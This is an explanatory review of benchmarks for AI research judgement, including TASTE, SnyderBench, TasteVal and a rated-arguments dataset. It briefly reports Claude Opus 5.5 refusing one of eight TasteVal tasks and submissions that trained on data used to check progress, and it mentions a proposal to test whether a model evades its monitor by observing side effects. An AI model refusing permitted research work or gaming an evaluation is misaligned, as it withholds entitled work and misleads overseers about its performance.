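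AI safety research looks for ways to prevent harm from AI systems. One of the proposals would test whether a model gets better at evading its monitoring system if it can observe that system's side effects, such as delays. Before starting, a laboratory has to decide whether this project is worth several months of work, and it can't look up the answer.

### Rating alone, then in pairs

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each of 45 questions that might motivate a project, and a mostly automated process picked three per question for quality and variety. The 135 selected proposals were probably fairly close in quality, which makes agreement harder to reach. On a scale from 1 to 5, 72% of the researchers' overall scores were a 2 or a 3.

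The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them rated the proposals for each question. They gave every proposal one score for its research question and expected result, one for its approach and one for its overall quality. They also ranked the three proposals, with ties allowed, wrote notes, and said whether their confidence in judging that set was weak, medium or strong. The instructions defined the overall scores by the kind of author who might have had the idea:

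| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | A full-time, experienced researcher |
| 4 | A research fellow on a good day |
| 3 | A research fellow |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a person |
| 1 | A typical language model |

These descriptions are easy for a researcher to picture, but they could lead raters to look for machine phrasing instead of weak ideas. The instructions warned against this.

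Working alone, researchers had 90 minutes to rate the proposals for five questions, or 6 minutes per proposal. They then spent 60 minutes in pairs discussing where their ratings differed, or 4 minutes per proposal. Afterwards, each researcher revised their own scores, without having to agree with their partner. At this pace, the ratings took about 90 hours of researchers' time.

Baig and colleagues summarise one of these conversations. The first researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. This researcher considered it the simplest first step and had not seen any papers on it. The second researcher thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal, citing existing research. By the end, they understood each other's reasons better. The first researcher gave both proposals a 3 but still ranked their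 original choice slightly higher, and the second didn't change their ranking.

### When discussion raised agreement

Partners who have just talked may agree because one persuaded the other. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair who had rated the same proposals. These two were held-out raters, because they had taken no part in the conversation. The table shows how often they agreed on which of two proposals was better, leaving out ties:

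| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Agreement over all judgements fell slightly after discussion. Talking can bring partners closer to each other without bringing them closer to the other pair. Agreement was clear only for strong-confidence judgements after discussion, where it reached 68%. That corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36, much the same as for the physicians in HealthBench.

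Discussion may have made researchers' confidence more informative. A researcher who hears a good counterargument may keep the same preference but lower their confidence from strong to medium, so the judgements that remain strong have survived a challenge. This would also explain why agreement fell in the other two groups, though the study did not test it.

The evidence that discussion helped confident researchers is weaker than it appears in the table. The increase from 59% to 68% is only about one standard error, because it compares 70 pairs of preferences with 58. Baig and colleagues also tried averaging a confident researcher's first score with their partner's, without discussion. That gave 57%, which they take as a sign that discussion adds something averaging does not. The difference between 57% and 68% could also be chance.

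The evidence is stronger for larger differences in score. When a confident researcher's scores for two proposals on the same question differed by at least two points, agreement was close to chance before discussion and 83% afterwards, though the 83% comes from only 18 comparisons. For proposals on different questions, agreement rose from below 60% to 79%. The 79% comes from 135 comparisons, but these reused the same scores many times, so they contain less information than 135 independent comparisons would.

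### From thousands of comparisons to 92

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues considered every pair of proposals that the same researcher had scored, including proposals written for different questions. A pair had to pass three filters:

1. The researcher had strong confidence about both proposals after discussion.
2. The researcher's overall scores for the two differed by at least two points.
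3. Neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

Suppose a researcher with strong confidence scores the three proposals for one question 4, 2 and 3, and the three for another question 2, 3 and 1. Six proposals make 15 pairs, but only five have a gap of at least two points. The proposal that scored 4 appears in three of those five, and so does the one that scored 1. The third filter is needed because proposals with extreme scores appear in so many pairs. Without it, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that passed the first two filters.

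If each researcher rated an equal share of the proposals, their scores contained about 14,000 comparisons, so the first two filters kept roughly 1% of them. The cap reduced the remaining 166 pairs to 92, covering 50 proposals. In 74 of those 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions.

Checking the labels was harder for those 74, because often no held-out researcher had rated both proposals. Baig and colleagues instead compared a held-out score for each proposal, sometimes from two different people. One person scoring more harshly than the other could alone reverse the result, and the study did not standardise the scores as translation evaluators sometimes do. The held-out scores agreed with the labels in 77% of the 85 pairs where they were not tied. Agreement was 83% among the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

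A model could score higher than 77% on the benchmark. If each pair has one right answer, and the labels and the held-out comparisons are equally reliable and their errors are independent, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87%.

### Which disagreements can discussion resolve?

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had Claude Fable 5 summarise them and sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. Because a model did the sorting, the shares are approximate:

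| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability (how feasible a project is) and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
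| Other | 19% |

Discussion can correct misreadings almost completely, because one partner can point to the sentence the other missed. It can also help when only one partner knows a relevant paper. These two causes together account for about a quarter of the disagreements. Clearer writing would have prevented some of the misreadings, and would take less than an hour of two researchers' time.

Disagreements about whether a technique will work on future models are harder to resolve. Researchers can exchange evidence, but sometimes only the experiment will settle the question, and they are rating the proposal to help decide whether to run it. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals closer to their own specialties. That should reduce gaps in knowledge, though specialists in the same technique may still expect different results.

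No experiment can settle whether a safe, modest project is better than a risky, ambitious one. A laboratory could tell raters how much weight to give novelty, and their agreement would probably rise. But that weight would reflect the laboratory's own priorities, and another laboratory could reasonably choose a different one. Evaluators who need a single label must therefore either set such priorities themselves or accept that confident experts will sometimes disagree.

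### Delphi and IDEA

Structured discussion among experts is much older than AI evaluation. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963, after using it to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to reduce US munitions output by a given amount. The experts answer without meeting, and a coordinator sends them anonymous information about the others' answers and reasons. They then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Keeping the experts apart prevents a famous or forceful person from dominating, but it also means that it takes longer to discover when someone has misread the question.

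In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts first research the question and give a private estimate. After seeing everyone's estimates, they discuss the differences and what the question means. They then give a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates, usually by averaging.

Baig and colleagues say their method resembles IDEA. In both, people judge privately, discuss their judgements and then revise them privately, though each TASTE conversation has only two people. The main difference is that IDEA ends by combining the whole group's estimates, while each TASTE label comes from one confident researcher.

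Averaging the first-round ratings would not have made them reliable. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of four researchers' scores would have a reliability of only about 0.3, and reaching 0.8 would take around 40 researchers, four times as many as the study had.

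Averaging after discussion may be more promising. Baig and colleagues cite Navajas and colleagues (2018), who had thousands of people answer general-knowledge questions and then discuss them in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. General-knowledge questions have right answers that one member of a group may know, so the result may not hold for research proposals. An evaluator could test this by having several pairs discuss the same proposals and checking whether their average rating predicts the preferences of a new pair.

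### How models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. For the main results they gave each model the researchers' instructions and asked it to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. They averaged its answers over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original questions. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
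| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

The order of the models means very little. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, beat Opus 5, which is larger and nine months newer. The 19 models' scores had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points. If every model had tossed coins, the expected standard deviation would have been about 5.2 points and the expected best score almost 60%. The order also changed when Baig and colleagues asked each model for its own opinion instead of a prediction. Opus 5 rose to 62% and Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

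There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it was the only model that improved with effort both at comparing proposals and at scoring them one at a time.

Many models were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the most affected model's probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. For some models, repeating the question in the same order changed the probabilities as much as swapping did. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the final scores averaged over both orders.

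Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions to ignore this. This criterion dominated their explanations in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. With the question visible, Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of pairs that answered different questions and 31% of pairs that answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. There were only 18 of these pairs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

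A further test suggests that models recognised some of what the researchers valued but gave it little weight. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel, as separate questions. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgements of importance, which had little relation to the researchers' preferences. Their judgements of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own overall preferences. Different priorities may therefore explain much of the gap between models and researchers, and they also caused a fifth of the disagreements among the researchers.

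A model can also score low on this benchmark by misjudging just a few proposals. Four proposals appear ten times each, so they account for 40 of the 92 pairs. If a model guesses on the other 52 pairs and gets half of them right, but misjudges three of those four proposals every time they appear and judges the fourth correctly, it scores 36 out of 92, or 39%. Its taste may be as good as that of a model that scored 50%.

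### How much the labels can support

The filters keep the easy pairs, in which one researcher saw a large difference and felt sure of it. A manager choosing among twenty decent proposals mostly faces the close decisions that the filters removed, so TASTE cannot show how well a model or a person would handle those. The filtering does make the models' results more striking, because they had trouble with pairs that a researcher found clear.

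Baig and colleagues also used the same ratings to justify the filters and to estimate the 77%, so a new set of ratings might produce less agreement. The figure also depends on which pairs are dropped under the cap, and random choices gave figures from 70% to 82%. Four of the researchers rated proposals for another 24 questions, which came from a slightly different process. They agreed much less on these, and the researchers left those ratings out of the benchmark.

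Ten raters is a small group, and even fewer of them supplied the labels. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so 71% of the benchmark reflects the tastes of two people. The held-out scores come from all ten researchers, which makes them a useful check on the labels. But in 16 pairs, most of the held-out comparisons contradicted the label, so a model that disagrees with the label on one of these pairs may have made the better choice.

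Comparing the models with the researchers also requires care, because the researchers whose scores produced the 77% had discussed the proposals, while the models worked alone. Without the 40 pairs that involve the four most frequent proposals, agreement among researchers falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. With only 52 pairs left, this gap could easily be due to chance. Most of the other models still do much worse than the researchers.

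Ten minutes per proposal is also short for a decision about months of work. Baig and colleagues saw the consequences when they had researchers compare model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without a discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time. Raters who are close to guessing will produce a win rate near 50% whatever the quality of the proposals, so the even split is weak evidence that the model had caught up, and Baig and colleagues rightly attribute it mostly to noise.

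In December 2025 they tried a more realistic test. They picked two of 40 proposals from an earlier model-based system and submitted them to a real selection meeting for Anthropic's research fellowship, without telling the people choosing the projects that a model had written them. Nobody noticed. One proposal came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Two hand-picked proposals are little evidence about models' ideas in general, but the people judging them were making a real decision about which projects to select.

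Even if the researchers agreed perfectly, the proposal they preferred might not be better, because they came from two closely connected organisations and may share assumptions about which techniques are promising. Evaluators could learn more by also funding some lower-rated projects and comparing the results, but this would take months and someone would still have to judge them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using tasks in which the experiments themselves produce a score.

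## SnyderBench and TasteVal: expert panels and measured results as tests of research judgement

Choosing a research question and designing a study to answer it are separate skills. The labels Baig and colleagues used for safety proposals combined both in one overall score, whereas in SnyderBench, a test of political science research, graders judge each separately. TasteVal sets the question in advance, runs the experiments that a model designs, and scores the results, so nobody has to rate the designs.

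### Better designs, weaker questions

SnyderBench, from Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), compares AI models with Jim Snyder, a prominent political economist and one of Hall's former advisers. Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. After seeing summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, the models made 15 attempts each and produced over 260 usable proposals in total.

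The graders were AI models and doctoral candidates in American politics. They saw a model's proposal next to a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They said which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach us more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

A design can fail even when the question is good. Suppose researchers want to know whether holding office helps politicians win the next election. Comparing incumbents with challengers would be misleading, because incumbents may have won the first time by being better candidates. A natural experiment avoids this by using a situation where something close to chance separates similar people. The researchers could compare candidates who barely won the first election with those who barely lost.

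Early models mostly proposed crude designs, such as comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, nearly all new frontier models beat Snyder on design, and Hall and Myers found that these models had learned to look for natural experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons, according to the Chinese outlet DoNews.

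The models did much worse at choosing a question. DoNews reports that no model released before 2026 won more than half of these comparisons, and that no OpenAI model has done so since. Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model that clearly beat Snyder. That could be luck, since each model supplied at most 15 proposals and the newer Fable 5.2 did not clearly win.

Neither comparison was entirely fair. The comparison of study designs favoured the models, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old and standards for this kind of design have risen since. Snyder's studies also had to work in practice, whereas a proposal can rely on records that turn out not to exist. The comparison of research questions favoured Snyder, because it set the models' ordinary attempts against Snyder's highly cited papers and left out any weak ideas that Snyder had dropped. A model could therefore lose most of these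 comparisons and still choose better questions than Snyder typically does.

Spotting a bad design is also a different skill from writing a good one. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whether the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals were sound. The soundness labels came from conference reviewers' scores for the finished papers. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When the researchers told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong, these averages fell to 36.2% and 19.9%.

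Averaging the accuracy on sound and unsound proposals gives 58.9% with the first prompt and 58.2% with the second, where guessing would give 50%. The stricter prompt therefore made the models reject more proposals without making them more accurate. The reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores, so 12 researchers also judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

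### Why graders disagreed about the questions

The human graders in SnyderBench did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers offer two explanations for the models' poor results on this part of the test. Models may not yet have learned what makes political research important, which is hard to put into words. Or the importance of a question may not be a stable quality in such a field, so models would have nothing consistent to learn. Hall and Myers also wonder whether a good question is what Alex Imas calls a "relational good", something people value because a human created it.

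A preference for human authors is a poor explanation for the models' losses, because the comparisons were blind and graders could have acted on that preference only by guessing who had written each question.

Low agreement also doesn't prove that the graders shared no preference. Graders who each lean only modestly towards Snyder's questions would often disagree about a single pair, as the lawyers in JudgmentBench did, but their combined verdicts could still reveal the preference. Low agreement is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a model's overall win rate.

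A third possible explanation is the choice of graders. Doctoral candidates have finished few research projects, and Hall and Myers deliberately chose people who did not know Snyder's work well. Experienced political scientists could judge the same pairs and discuss them, as the safety researchers did. If separate groups of them then agreed, it would seem that models could learn to judge importance. If they still disagreed after correcting each other's misreadings, the second explanation would become more convincing.

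### How TasteVal measures judgement

Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe, of P-Zero Research, avoid the disagreement by measuring only how well a model chooses experiments for a given research problem and learns from the results. TasteVal has eight tasks from AI development, which they keep secret so that models cannot train on them.

They did publish one task that they left out of the test. The task is to choose 500 million tokens of training text, from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, that will make a small model good at predicting text in all nine. Each language counts equally in the score, but the pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving every language an equal share would mean using the Zulu text nearly five times. Training the model will test a researcher's view on whether this is worthwhile.

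The model being tested describes each experiment in words instead of writing code, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the results. This prevents programming skill from being mistaken for scientific judgement. The cycle continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100 processor or 120 hours have passed in total. The tested model receives scores for its attempts on one dataset, but its final score comes from another dataset that it has no access to.

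The 24 human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task. Many had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

Suppose the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a final score on each of two tasks. On the first, a model reaches the same score after 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. On the second, the model finishes with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Sherburn and Jaffe combine such results with a geometric mean, which here is √(2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.71. The ordinary average would be 1.125, which would put the model ahead of the expert even though it was twice as fast on one task and four times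 slower on the other.

The newest models are compared with the experts indirectly, by multiplying a ratio that compares the model with Claude Opus 5 by one that compares Opus 5 with the experts. A direct comparison would give a model no credit for improving on the expert's final score.

### What the multiplier shows

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computation as the best expert. The 95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, is wide mainly because there are few tasks and multipliers often differ enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. The test compared the models' average over six runs with the best human attempt, which put the models at a disadvantage. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's run cost $9,123.

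Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, which don't take speed into account, have improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months. The models' speed at finding good solutions has therefore grown faster than their ability to improve on those solutions.

The strongest experts were still better at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the transcripts Sherburn and Jaffe reviewed, these experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

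Sherburn and Jaffe had another model classify 540 model submissions along with the experts' submissions, and it found no newly invented component in either group. Most of the experts' submissions combined published methods, and 40 hours may be too short for anything more original.

The main thing left untested is the choice of problem, because Sherburn and Jaffe had already decided that each task was worth solving and how to score it. They also hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the scoring method when they worked, so the lower figures don't show how the models would compare with people who couldn't.

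### When there is no score to improve

Opus 4.8, an older model than Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best experts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 two research questions with no score attached. Both came from unpublished papers, so it could not look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data in tables differ from the data a model started with.

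For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own running costs and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The model ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all of its technical problems, and the reviewers found its first hypotheses reasonable. But it gave up on those hypotheses after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. In the second project, it tried a few possible warning signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

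The model spent less than half of its $3,000 on either project. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the model mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

On TasteVal, a model can use its score to measure progress, whereas here the model had to decide whether a failed test meant that the idea was wrong or the test was poor. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, although the studies also used different software, and two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

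The reviewers knew that a model had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these limitations because ordinary peer review is so inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, that rate of disagreement gives a kappa of only 0.33.

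Bias might turn a weak acceptance into a weak rejection, but it is less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2. Some of the faults are also easy for others to verify. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. A stronger test would have the reviewers also grade another human team's attempt at the same question, with the sources hidden. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, two of the researchers say they would like to add "adversarial collaborators" to the team, presumably people who expect the opposite result.

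### Rating arguments instead of answers

For some questions, such as whether humans have free will, no experiment can score an answer and experts disagree. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), experts rate arguments about such questions instead of the answers. Each item pairs a position with a critique. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 overall and on narrower criteria, such as whether its claims are correct and whether it attacks a central part of the position.

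One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the statement about her belief already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05, because reporting that someone holds a moral belief is not a moral claim. Another critique is that calling all her beliefs true also endorses her moral views. It received 0.95, 1 and 1. People can agree on these scores without agreeing about where morality comes from. An older model, Claude Opus 4, gave the first critique 0.9.

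To test agreement, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them and revising their scores. On a measure that combined the criteria, each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. Some of this convergence was inevitable, because the final average included the raters' own revised scores. No held-out raters checked the revised scores.

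The three large disagreements that remained were about what a text meant, whether an example was intuitively convincing, and whether the position had already allowed for the objection. But in one case, raters who disagreed about a critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is good evidence that arguments can be easier to rate than answers.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version with 1,461 arguments. They estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 out of 100, because the human ratings contain errors. Epoch AI explains that the score is based on the correlation with the experts' ratings. If 85 means a correlation of 0.85, the ratings have a reliability of about 0.85² = 0.72.

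That is far above the figure of about 0.09 implied by researchers' first ratings of safety proposals. Part of the gap must come from the material, since the critiques range from worthless to decisive while the proposals were of similar quality. The ratings also depend heavily on Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every argument, and most arguments have no second rating.

The same approach might help with research questions. Graders who can't agree which of two political studies is more important might still agree that one proposal gives a better argument for its importance. But a persuasive writer could then beat someone with a better question, so this would not replace judging the question itself.

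### When results can replace raters

A measured result can replace a rater's opinion when people accept the score as the goal and the result arrives in time to be useful. TasteVal meets both conditions because its tasks have fixed scores and take only days. Both conditions also often hold when a laboratory is choosing between two ways to train the same model.

Measured results still contain errors. Sherburn and Jaffe repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even someone who knew an experiment's true average score would mispredict a single run, typically by at least a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next. Repeating experiments reduces such errors, much as adding raters reduces errors in a panel's ratings. People also have to check that a model earned its score honestly. On TasteVal, people reviewed every submission that an automated auditor flagged. The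 most common violation was training on the data used to check progress.

Results are much less useful for choosing between problems. Suppose one project makes training 5% cheaper and another explains why a model sometimes lies. Both have succeeded, but their results have no common unit to show which was the better choice. Results also exist only for projects that somebody carried out, and some take years to appear.

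*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research judgement, had models compare summaries of papers and predict which would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but the paper suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. A small technique that anyone can add to their code may collect citations within months, while other researchers take years to build on a deeper result. Citations also depend on the author's reputation and how well the study turned out, so they cannot isolate the quality of the original question.

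Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) test another substitute in eight social sciences by training models on records of which research was published and in which tier of journal. This gives a model far more examples than a panel could rate. But a journal's decision is a judgement by editors and reviewers, so the model also learns their inconsistencies and any preference they have for fashionable topics.
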